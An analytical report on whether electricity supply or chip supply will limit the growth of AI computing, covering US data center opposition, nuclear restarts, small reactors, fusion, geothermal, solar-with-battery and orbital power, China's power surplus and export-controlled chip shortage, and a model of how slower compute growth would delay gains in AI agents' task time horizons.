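Electricity prices affect the pace of data center construction mainly through politics. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwest were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, and an independent market monitor attributed up to a quarter of the increase to data centers, according to Ostrovsky. Cornell University researchers found that data centers in four grids paid 38% of the infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. On November 3, 2026, voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, Arshad reports.

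*Data centers set to eat up 20% of US power by 2035* (Evans, 2026) reports that opponents blocked or delayed an estimated $152 billion of data center projects in 2025. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that is about 5 GW. If the $152 billion excludes chips, the affected capacity could be three times as large. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned capacity faced new risk after the November elections, most heavily in Texas, Ohio and Georgia.

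Few of those 191 GW would have opened soon anyway, since the total is about three times what the grid could connect by 2035 at its record pace. Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June that the moratoria of the time were harmless for the same reason. The four Indiana counties they name had no data centers, and Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. Their list is out of date because they wrote before New York became the first state to freeze large data center construction, and before the November votes. Their main point probably still holds for 2026 and 2027, since most sites due to open by then have their permits. Opposition now is more likely to have an effect from 2028, when projects that are still looking for land would have opened.

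It can also hurt well-funded projects, including a Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. Oracle planned two separate gas-turbine plants there, each expected to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter rules apply. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, received about 7,155 public comments and ordered a hearing. In April 2026 Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

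The fuel cells still needed a new pipeline to bring them gas. New Mexico's land office had refused to let it cross state land. In May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines, began a full review that included alternative routes. Oracle told investors in June that it would hand the campus over to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

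The delay at this campus looks closer to two years than a few months, and money hasn't shortened it. Oracle can install the chips elsewhere if it has another site with spare power. Because the country has so little vacant data center space, Oracle may have to take that site from another customer.

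## Nuclear, fusion, geothermal and orbital solar: can new power sources arrive in time?

On January 16, 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview in Davos that future AI would use far more electricity than people expected. "There's no way to get there without a breakthrough," he said (Dastin, *OpenAI CEO Altman says at Davos future AI depends on energy breakthrough*, 2024). Fortune (2024) quotes a longer version, in which he named fusion, radically cheaper solar power with storage, "or something at massive scale". He also said that none of the technologies that could meet the demand burn carbon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says We Still Don’t Know How Much Energy AI Will Need* (2024). Altman had a financial interest in the claim, having invested $375 million in the fusion company Helion in 2021.

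Altman didn't give a date or a number of gigawatts, or say what he meant by "there". His claim would be true if continued AI progress needed more electricity than existing kinds of power plant could supply in time, at a price AI companies would pay. Without the condition about carbon, "something at massive scale" could mean a lot of ordinary gas plants. The carbon part of the claim has already turned out wrong, since gas turbines power Colossus 2 and will supply several Stargate sites.

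A rough yardstick is Smith and colleagues' central forecast that American data centers will use an average of 74 GW in 2030, about 52 GW more than in 2025. If demand grows by the same percentage each year, about 23 GW of that increase will come by 2028. Not all of this demand is for AI, though Anthropic expects much faster growth.

### Restarting closed reactors

A conventional nuclear plant splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. Reopening a closed plant avoids most of the construction. Companies are trying to reopen three American reactors with a combined capacity of 2.25 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers*.

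Microsoft's project is Three Mile Island Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, next to the reactor that partly melted down in 1979. Unit 1 closed in 2019 because its electricity cost too much. Its owner, Constellation, has renamed it the Crane Clean Energy Center and is spending $1.6 billion to reopen it. That is about $1,900 per kilowatt for the 835 MW reactor, compared with $3,000 for a new gas plant now. Microsoft has agreed to buy all its output for 20 years.

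Constellation expects to restart Crane in 2027 and says the work is ahead of schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September 2026 but still has to approve changes to the plant's license.

Connecting Crane to the grid nearly took longer than restarting its reactor. Earlier projections had the plant coming online only in 2031, according to The Daily Upside's *Regulator Helps Constellation Energy Fast-Track Three Mile Island Revival*. In June 2026 federal regulators let Constellation transfer 760 MW of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. The Philadelphia plant can't keep using those rights, so the region may gain less than Crane's 835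 MW of dependable capacity.

The 800 MW Palisades plant in Michigan is further along but has had more trouble. While its owner, Holtec, was loading fuel, a fuel assembly tipped over inside the reactor, and workers later retrieved it. The NRC also found that employees in two departments were afraid to raise safety concerns, according to The National's *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings* (2026). In mid-November the plant had fuel but wasn't producing power, and its restart had slipped by a year, according to Michigan Public's *Palisades submits plan to encourage workers to report safety concerns* (2026).

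The US energy secretary has said Palisades will restart by the end of 2026 (UA.News' *US energy secretary says Palisades will restart by end of 2026*), but a source close to Holtec told The National that the company hoped for March 2027, which looks more realistic.

The remaining project is Duane Arnold in Iowa, which NextEra Energy plans to reopen for Google in 2029 with a capacity of 615 MW. Few restarts beyond these three are possible, because owners have dismantled most other closed American reactors.

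### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors also split uranium, but each one produces at most a few hundred megawatts. Developers hope to make the parts in factories and build the same design many times, which should make each reactor cheaper and faster to build than the last.

Google's partner is Kairos Power, whose reactors use molten fluoride salt instead of water to carry heat away from the fuel. The salt stays liquid at high temperatures without high pressure, so the reactor doesn't need the thick pressure vessel of a conventional plant. Kairos's first reactor meant to supply power, Hermes 2 in Tennessee, should start in 2030 with a capacity of up to 50 MW, up from the 28 MW originally planned. The company's agreement with Google covers 500 MW by 2035.

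Kairos Power broke ground on Hermes 2 in April, while it was still building the foundations of a smaller test reactor next door (Kairos Power, 2026). By September it had used a full mockup of the reactor cavity to test the concrete shielding and remote maintenance (World Nuclear News, *Kairos completes first phase of testing in ETU 3 reactor mockup*, 2026). Hermes 2 will feed the regional grid, and Google will get credit for the clean energy.

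Data center operators have signed conditional agreements with small-reactor projects for 45 GW, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. That equals 900 plants the size of Hermes 2. These agreements help developers raise money, but they usually let the buyer withdraw if the reactor is late or too expensive. The 45 GW therefore measures buyers' interest and has no delivery date.

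The first BWRX-300, a more conventional 300 MW reactor under construction in Ontario, will miss its October 2030 target and exceed its budget of C$7.7 billion (US$5.4 billion), as The Vanguard USA's *OPG* (2026) reports. The utility once hoped to finish as early as 2028, but now expects to take until mid-2027 just to work out a new schedule and cost. Even the original budget was US$18,000 per kilowatt, about six times the cost of a gas plant.

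Later reactors should be cheaper. The budget for all four planned at the site is C$20.9 billion, which leaves an average of C$4.4 billion for each of the three after the first. But a builder can't learn much from the first reactor until it is finished.

American regulators have become less of an obstacle. The NRC (2026) has issued three construction permits for advanced reactors this year, including its first in nearly 60 years for a high-temperature gas-cooled design. But a permit only allows construction to begin, and the Ontario project shows how long the remaining work can take.

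### Fusion

Fusion releases energy by joining light atoms when they are hot and dense enough. No machine has yet produced more electricity from fusion than it consumed.

In 2023 Helion agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from a fusion plant that would come online by 2028 and reach at least 50 MW after a one-year ramp-up (TRT World, *Microsoft signs energy deal with nuclear fusion company Helion*). The plant, called Orion, is under construction in Washington State. In June 2026 the state granted the licenses Helion needed to start constructing the generator building (Paleja, 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*).

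Most fusion designs use heat to make steam. Helion instead fires pulses of current through magnets, which squeeze a plasma (a hot gas of charged particles) until its atoms fuse. The plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field. This generates a current that recharges the machine's capacitors, as OKdiario's *Hasta 175 millones de dólares para fabricar chips en casa* explains.

A simplified calculation shows why this matters. If each pulse takes an energy *E*, fusion adds *F*, and the machine recovers a fraction *r* of the total as electricity, it comes out ahead only if

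r × (E + F) > E, or F ÷ E > (1 − r) ÷ r

With 95% recovery, fusion has to add only about 5% to the energy of the pulse. With 80% recovery, it has to add 25%, and with 50%, it has to add 100%. Helion can therefore succeed with much weaker fusion than a steam-driven plant needs, but only if it recovers nearly all the energy it puts in.

Neuhauser reports in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (2026) that two physicists doubt Helion's design can work. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris, Helion's current prototype, probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to offset its losses. Karl Lackner questioned Helion's assumption that the fuel's atomic nuclei can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Hot electrons radiate energy away, so the losses grow if the two reach similar temperatures. Helion replies that it recovers electricity far more efficiently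 than older estimates suggest, and that each pulse ends before the nuclei cool. This reply is hard to check because Helion shares less data than its competitors.

Helion's fusion machine, Polaris, has reached 150 million degrees Celsius, and the company thinks a commercial plant needs 250 to 300 million, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Microsoft AI demands more power. Can a WA fusion company supply it?*. Helion originally hoped Polaris would produce net electricity in 2024, but now aims only to show that the machine can turn some fusion energy into electricity.

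The company has also removed from its website a prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. It now promises "initial operations" that year, without defining the term, and a Helion executive said that full power won't come before 2029 or 2030. A 2029 date would still fit the one-year ramp-up in the original deal. Helion owes Microsoft penalties if it misses the contract's deadline, so it has a reason to get something running in 2028. But even if Orion fully succeeds, it would supply Microsoft with only a twentieth of a gigawatt.

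### Enhanced geothermal

Ordinary geothermal plants need places where hot water or steam already flows underground. In enhanced geothermal, a company drills into hot rock, opens cracks in it with high-pressure water, and circulates water through the cracks to bring up heat for a turbine. This greatly increases the number of possible sites.

Fervo Energy (2026) began commercial operation at Cape Station in Utah on September 30, one day before its contractual deadline. The first unit produces 33 MW and took 23 months to build. Two more should bring the total to about 100 MW by January 1, 2027, and another 400 MW is under construction for 2028.

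Fervo has delivered something new on time, unlike Helion or the builders of the Ontario reactor. It aims to cut construction time to 18 months per unit and has signed binding contracts for more than a gigawatt across its projects. If its capacity doubled every year after 2028, it would have about 2 GW in 2030 and 8 GW in 2032.

That growth depends on lower costs, and Canary Media's *In global first, a next-gen geothermal plant goes live* lists cost among the industry's remaining barriers. A few months of operation can't show how quickly the rock will cool as water carries its heat away. If it cools too soon, Fervo will have to drill more wells to maintain output.

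### Solar panels with batteries

Solar power needs no scientific breakthrough, but data centers also run at night. The following estimate assumes a very sunny site, such as the deserts of the American Southwest, where a gigawatt of panels produces about 6 GWh on an average day and perhaps 4.5 GWh on a winter day. It also assumes that the panels power the data center directly for eight hours a day, that batteries power it for the other 16, and that the batteries return 88% of the energy put into them.

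| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct supply in the daytime | 1 GW × 8 hours | 8 GWh |
| Supply from batteries | 1 GW × 16 hours | 16 GWh |
| Energy needed to charge the batteries | 16 ÷ 0.88 | 18.2 GWh |
| Total needed from the panels each day | 8 + 18.2 | 26.2 GWh |
| Panels needed on an average day | 26.2 ÷ 6 | 4.4 GW |
| Panels needed on a winter day | 26.2 ÷ 4.5 | 5.8 GW |

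One gigawatt of near-constant supply therefore takes about 6 GW of panels and 16 GWh of batteries. At six acres per megawatt, the panels cover about 56 square miles, or two and a half times the area of Manhattan. In 2025 Masdar, a state-owned energy company in Abu Dhabi, announced a project of similar proportions, which would combine 5.2 GW of panels with 19 GWh of batteries to supply a constant gigawatt, starting in 2027.

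At $1 per watt for panels and $200 per kilowatt-hour for batteries, the equipment costs about $9.2 billion. That is three times as much as a gas plant, but there is no fuel to buy. Spread over 20 years at 7% interest, it comes to about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, before land and upkeep. AI developers can afford that, because paying 10 cents instead of 8 would raise the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center, including its chips, by about 2%.

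Long cloudy spells are the main weakness of solar panels with batteries. If winter output fell by 60%, the panels would produce only about 11 GWh a day, and the batteries would run out on the second day. Storing enough electricity for a cloudy week would cost far more, so most sites would keep gas generators or a grid connection for the few days a year when they need it. A site used only for training could also slow down until the weather improved.

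Technology companies signed about 40% of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA. One data center operator has also agreed to a battery project that the IEA describes as the largest ever by energy capacity, four times the size of the previous largest.

### Data centers in orbit

A satellite can fly along the line between day and night and stay in almost constant sunlight. Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, compared with about 1 kilowatt at noon on a clear day on the ground. A panel in a sunny desert averages roughly 25% of its noon output over the year, so the same panel in orbit would produce

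1.36 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 5.4 times as much energy

Google, which is developing an orbital project called Suncatcher, claims that a solar panel in orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on the ground. That figure is consistent with a comparison to a less sunny location, where panels average 17% of their rated output. A satellite in constant sunlight also needs very little battery storage. It avoids the wait for a grid connection and local opposition, which may matter more to developers than the extra energy.

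But everything has to reach orbit by rocket. In February 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX wants to launch up to a million data center satellites, assumed 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton of satellite. One gigawatt would then weigh about 10,000 tons and take 100 flights of a rocket that carries 100 tons. At $2,000 per kilogram, roughly today's price on the cheapest large rockets, the launches would cost around $20 billion. That is more than twice the cost of the panels and batteries for a desert site, and it doesn't include the satellites. Google thinks prices could fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. Launching a gigawatt would then cost about $2 billion, and orbit might compete with the desert site.

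Chips in space also have no air or water to carry their heat away. They have to radiate it, and the amount depends on the temperature of the radiator:

heat radiated per square meter = emissivity × (5.67 × 10^-8) × temperature^4

At 57 °C (330 kelvin) and an emissivity of 0.9, each side of a flat radiator gives off about 600 watts per square meter. Shedding a gigawatt of heat would take about 0.8 square kilometers of two-sided radiator, and somewhat more because the radiator also absorbs heat from the Sun and Earth. The solar panels would be larger, covering about 3.3 square kilometers at 22% efficiency. Cooling is therefore a serious engineering problem, but it doesn't rule the idea out.

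Repair may be a harder problem for orbital data centers. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty chips or chip memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, a rate of about 9% of the chips per year. On the ground, a technician can replace a broken part the same day. If every such fault in orbit disabled a chip for good, more than a third of the chips would be lost after five years. Restarting would fix some faults, and Google found that its TPUs could tolerate more radiation than they would receive on a five-year mission. But electricity makes up less than a tenth of a data center's cost, so losing even a tenth of the chips' working life would cancel the savings from free sunlight.

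Training in orbit is also difficult because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Google proposes flying satellites within a few hundred meters of each other and connecting them by laser. It plans to launch two test satellites in early 2027. Musk predicted in February 2026 that space would be the cheapest place for AI computing within two to three years. For that to happen, launch prices would have to fall far faster than Google expects.

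### Delivery dates and demand

The table adds up the leading projects, assuming each meets the date its developer gave in late 2026. The solar row shows the most power data centers could get if they took all 40 GW of panels the United States installs each year from 2027, with batteries to match.

| Source | Expected date | Added by end of 2028 (GW) | Added by end of 2030 (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three reactor restarts | 2027–2029 | 1.6 | 2.25 |
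| Hermes 2 small reactor | 2030 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Helion's Orion fusion plant | Full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest | 0 | 0.05 |
| Cape Station geothermal plant | 2026–2028 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Google's test satellites | Early 2027 | Negligible | Negligible |
| Total of these projects | | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Solar with batteries, upper limit | Available now | 13 | 27 |
| Extra demand from American data centers since 2025 | | 23 | 52 |

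Even if every named project finishes on schedule, together they would supply about 9% of the extra demand by 2028 and 5 or 6% by 2030. Other projects will add to this, especially in geothermal, but new reactors take too long to add much power before 2030. The restarts will help particular companies and regions. Losing all three restarts would leave a gap of 2.25 GW, about two months of demand growth at the pace forecast for 2030.

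Solar with batteries is the only one of these sources that could supply tens of gigawatts this decade. It won't reach the upper limit, because other customers want panels too and many data centers are being built far from suitable desert. Gas will probably supply more of the growth to 2030 than solar. Small reactors and enhanced geothermal could matter in the early 2030s if their builders bring down costs. Orbital data centers depend on much cheaper launches. Fusion's arrival is the hardest to predict, since nobody has yet shown that Helion's method produces net electricity.

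Continued AI progress doesn't seem to depend on any of the unproven sources. Altman's claim is most plausible in its second version, cheap solar power with storage, and the price has already fallen far enough for AI companies to afford it. Supplying a constant 100 GW this way would take about 600 GW of panels, roughly what the world installs in a year. It would also take 1,600 GWh of batteries, compared with about 1,000 GWh used worldwide in 2024, mostly in electric cars. Those quantities would be hard to obtain quickly, but factories already make both products.

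## China: plentiful electricity, scarce chips

Chinese developers have plenty of electricity but can't legally import the best chips, whereas American developers can buy those chips but may wait years to connect them to the grid. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* (2026) estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips that China makes itself. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025; OpenAI alone had access to 1.7 million.

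### Spare electricity

China's generating capacity grew by about 540 GW in 2025, to 3,890 GW, according to its National Energy Administration. The United States added about 53 GW, according to the US Energy Information Administration. Solar panels, wind turbines and batteries made up most of the additions in both countries, so capacity overstates how much energy the new plants supply. Electricity use, a better guide, rose by about 500 TWh in China that year and by roughly 100 TWh in the United States. China's increase was slightly more than the 485 TWh that all the world's data centers used, according to the IEA.

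The next table roughly estimates spare supply from rounded official statistics. It compares the capacity of plants that can run on demand (coal, gas, oil, hydroelectric and nuclear) with peak demand in 2025, and sets aside a reserve for breakdowns.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that can run on demand | 1,940 GW | 900 GW |
| Highest demand in 2025 | 1,510 GW | 760 GW |
| Left over after a 15% reserve | about 200 GW | about 25 GW |

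Some of China's spare power plants are far from any data center, and its dams produce less electricity in dry months. But even a quarter of China's surplus would be twice what the United States has to spare.

### Export controls

The United States restricts exports to China of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and, since December 2024, high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The chip controls began in October 2022. A year later, the Commerce Department stopped using the speed of a chip's links to other chips to decide which chips to restrict, used computing power relative to chip size instead, and extended the controls to more chipmaking equipment, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

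Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with US export rules. China imported almost $18 billion worth, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents, before the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for it in April 2025. Washington lifted that restriction in July, but Beijing then limited imports.

Much the same happened with the H200, which is far more capable. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to allow sales, partly out of concern that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor to Nvidia. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that Huawei was falling further behind. The January 2026 rule capped sales to China at half of those to American customers, and the chips faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States. In May, Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* reported that ten Chinese companies had permission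 to buy the chips but had held back after guidance from their own government.

Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026, then announced on November 17 that it had stopped shipping them. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so those 600,000 would add about 30% to the computing power China had at the end of 2025. Beijing is therefore causing part of the shortage itself, to push companies toward Chinese chips.

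### Huawei's Ascend chips

Huawei is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis put its output of Ascend AI chips at 507,000 in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) projects 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output measured in computing power would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, at 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million.

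SMIC, the Chinese company that manufactures most of Huawei's chips, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines. It fits about half as many transistors into a square millimeter as TSMC does for Rubin. Its yield, the share of dies that work, is also poor. Yield falls exponentially with a die's area, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If half of all 400-square-millimeter dies worked, the share for 665-square-millimeter dies would be

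0.5^(665 ÷ 400) ≈ 32%

Those are roughly the sizes of the dies in Huawei's new Ascend 950 and its predecessor, the 910C. Huawei probably chose the smaller dies to get more working chips, but they leave less room for arithmetic circuits. The 950 has about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

Memory limits production even more than yield does. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 breaks down by memory supply:

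| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Fewer than one in six of these chips use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has started producing HBM3, although only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

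If Huawei relied only on Chinese HBM, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In an optimistic case, China would have 18 times as much capacity to make HBM by the end of 2030, and Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, still fewer than Nvidia is making in 2026. By then, Huawei's slower chips would limit it more than its memory supply.

### What Horinger trades for computing power

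Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs and delivers almost twice the computing power of Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, according to SemiAnalysis. Huawei's system uses more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. The table uses site estimates from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) and its page on Colossus 2.

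| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power (H100-equivalents) | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 2.1 kW | 0.85 kW |

Horinger needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing capacity. Matching Colossus 2 with Horinger's mix of chips would take

1,112,000 × 2.1 kW ≈ 2.3 GW

which is 1.4 GW more than Colossus 2 uses. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost about $1 billion a year, not counting cooling. That is affordable next to the $36 billion that Epoch AI estimates Colossus 2 cost to build. China could also supply it easily, since its electricity use grows by an average of 2.3 GW about every two weeks.

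The chips would be much harder to find. Horinger has about 112,000 Huawei Ascend chips, going by the counts in Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), so matching Colossus 2, a single data center, would take 1.5 million, which is as many as Huawei expects to make in all of 2026.

Even if every AI chip in China used as much power as Horinger's, 2 million H100-equivalents would need only about 6 GW including cooling, or 0.5% of the country's average electricity supply. Some data centers may also be waiting for chips. About 76% of server racks in the Horinger area are reportedly occupied, while data centers in major North American markets were almost full in late 2025. The two measures aren't quite comparable, because a customer can rent space and leave it empty. Weak demand, rather than a chip shortage, could also explain the unused racks.

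Newer Ascend chips won't necessarily save electricity. A building at Horinger due to open in 2028 should add 37,000 H100-equivalents and 135 MW, or 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent. The 950DT chips planned for it are slower at arithmetic than the 910C but have more memory bandwidth, so they may be better at running models than these figures suggest.

TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips at a gigawatt-scale site in Inner Mongolia, all for inference. That would be half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

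Horinger isn't China's largest AI site, so the 7% figure slightly understates the country's position. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a larger site in Inner Mongolia, possibly used by ByteDance, with 123,000 H100-equivalents, or 11% of Colossus 2. The estimates are also uncertain. Epoch AI lowered its figure for Horinger from 89,000 to 81,000 on the day it published the study. But no plausible correction would make electricity a tighter limit than chips in China.

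Comparing China with the United States gives weak evidence that chips matter more than electricity everywhere, because China's chip shortage is severe and comes largely from government policy, while the American power shortage is fairly mild. A fairer comparison would need a country with all the chips it wanted and no spare electricity, and no such country exists.

### Why Chinese models are only months behind

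Despite the chip shortage, Chinese models have been only about six months behind American ones. The countries' shares of computing power would suggest a longer delay. With training compute growing fourfold a year, a country with a seventh of the computing power would be behind by

ln(7) ÷ ln(4) ≈ 1.4 years

This is crude, because a model's quality depends on how much computing power its developer uses for training and research, not on a national total. Chinese developers may be able to devote a larger share of their chips to training and research because they have less customer demand to meet. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI.

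They have also cut services to keep computing power for training. In November 2026, DeepSeek began limiting the length of documents its chatbot would read, and Moonshot suspended new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July (Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*). Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly for lack of computing power.

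More efficient training is another explanation, and DeepSeek is the best-known example. If efficiency accounts for most of China's catching up, a chip shortage is less of an obstacle to AGI than it looks. But American developers can also adopt published methods and run them on more chips.

In distillation, a developer queries a stronger model many times and trains its own model on the answers, so it gets some of the benefit of the computing power that went into the original. This helps a follower stay close behind, but somebody still has to train the stronger model. To the extent that Chinese developers rely on distillation, their six-month lag is weak evidence of how much a worldwide chip shortage would slow progress, because in such a shortage there would be no better-supplied leader to copy.

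The 10% figure understates Chinese companies' computing power because it leaves out the chips they rent abroad. From 2023, they couldn't lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips through foreign affiliates, but they appeared to be free to rent them in countries such as Malaysia. According to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that rented foreign computing power makes up nearly a quarter of the Chinese supply, while the research firm Hutong puts it at about 30%. Including it would raise the Chinese share of the world's computing power to 13 or 14%. The United States would still have about five times as much.

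Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. It combined two methods. One starts from known allegations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for undetected cases and false reports. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The 90% range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Trade records support the view that smuggling is substantial, since China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024–25 but Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion. Smuggling and renting suggest that Chinese developers have depended on foreign chips more than the export rules would imply, and that better enforcement could still hurt them.

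That enforcement is getting stricter. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data center later starts serving a Chinese customer. The department says such rentals have been illegal since 2023, which National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) expects to surprise many companies.

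Tencent has said the rule could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model. Large companies can fall back on their stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are more exposed. American developers are also restricting distillation, so if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

DeepSeek's next flagship model, V5, may be a better test of whether Chinese chips can fill the gap. People familiar with the matter told the reporters that DeepSeek has been training it on Huawei's Ascend chips. An earlier attempt to train its R2 model on Ascends failed even with Huawei's engineers there to help, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. If V5 succeeds, it will remove much of the doubt about Huawei's software, and the number of chips Huawei can make will matter even more.

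## A model of how slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities

China's chip shortage is a poor guide to what would happen if computing power grew more slowly everywhere. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a simple mathematical model to estimate how long such a slowdown would delay AI capabilities. In its main example, the slowdown delays AI agents that can complete month-long software tasks with a 50% success rate from 2029 to 2033.

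### What the model forecasts

The model predicts *time horizon*, a measure of capability developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. For each agent, it fits a curve that relates the chance of success on a task to the time a person needs to do it. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

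An agent with a two-hour horizon is usually several times faster than a person at two-hour tasks, but it can't do everything a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals. The people METR times are also new to each project, so they take longer than an employee who already knows it.

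### Two trends and two equations

Whitfill and colleagues start from two observations. METR found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is growth of 3.3 times a year. Research and development (R&D) compute, which covers training and experiments but not serving customers, has also grown at a steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's R&D compute from tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and found that from 2018 to 2025 it grew at nearly the same rate as the time horizon of OpenAI's models.

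Those trends can't show that compute caused the progress, because any two quantities that grow at steady rates will track each other this way. The causal claim comes from two equations. The first relates capability to compute:

Y = F(A × C)

*Y* is the time horizon, *C* is training compute, and *A* is the quality of the algorithms. If a new method achieves the same result with half the compute, *A* doubles. The product of *A* and *C* is called effective compute, and *F* is whatever function turns it into a time horizon.

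The second equation describes how algorithms improve, and takes its form from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of research:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed of improvement and *E* is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra experiments help, and β (beta) sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If experiments grow quickly, this ratio rises and algorithms improve faster, until the growing difficulty of finding ideas catches up. The growth rate settles where the top and bottom of the ratio grow equally fast:

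growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E

Growth rates here are logarithmic, so halving fourfold growth gives twofold growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that settling takes only months when compute grows at its past rate.

Let γ (gamma) be the percentage rise in time horizon from a 1% rise in effective compute. Then

growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, and the equations combine into

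growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Time horizon and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If γ stays constant, time horizon will keep growing in proportion to R&D compute.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that γ is 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute with the same algorithms multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8. For λ ÷ β, they use an earlier estimate of 0.95 for OpenAI. This gives 0.454 × (1 + 0.95) ≈ 0.89, so time horizon should grow almost as fast as compute, as it did at OpenAI.

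The table shows what happens if compute growth halves. It counts a working month as 170 hours.

| | Compute growth continues | Compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in R&D compute, for example | 4 times a year | 2 times a year |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 7 months | 14 months |
| Growth in the time horizon | 3.3 times a year | 1.8 times a year |
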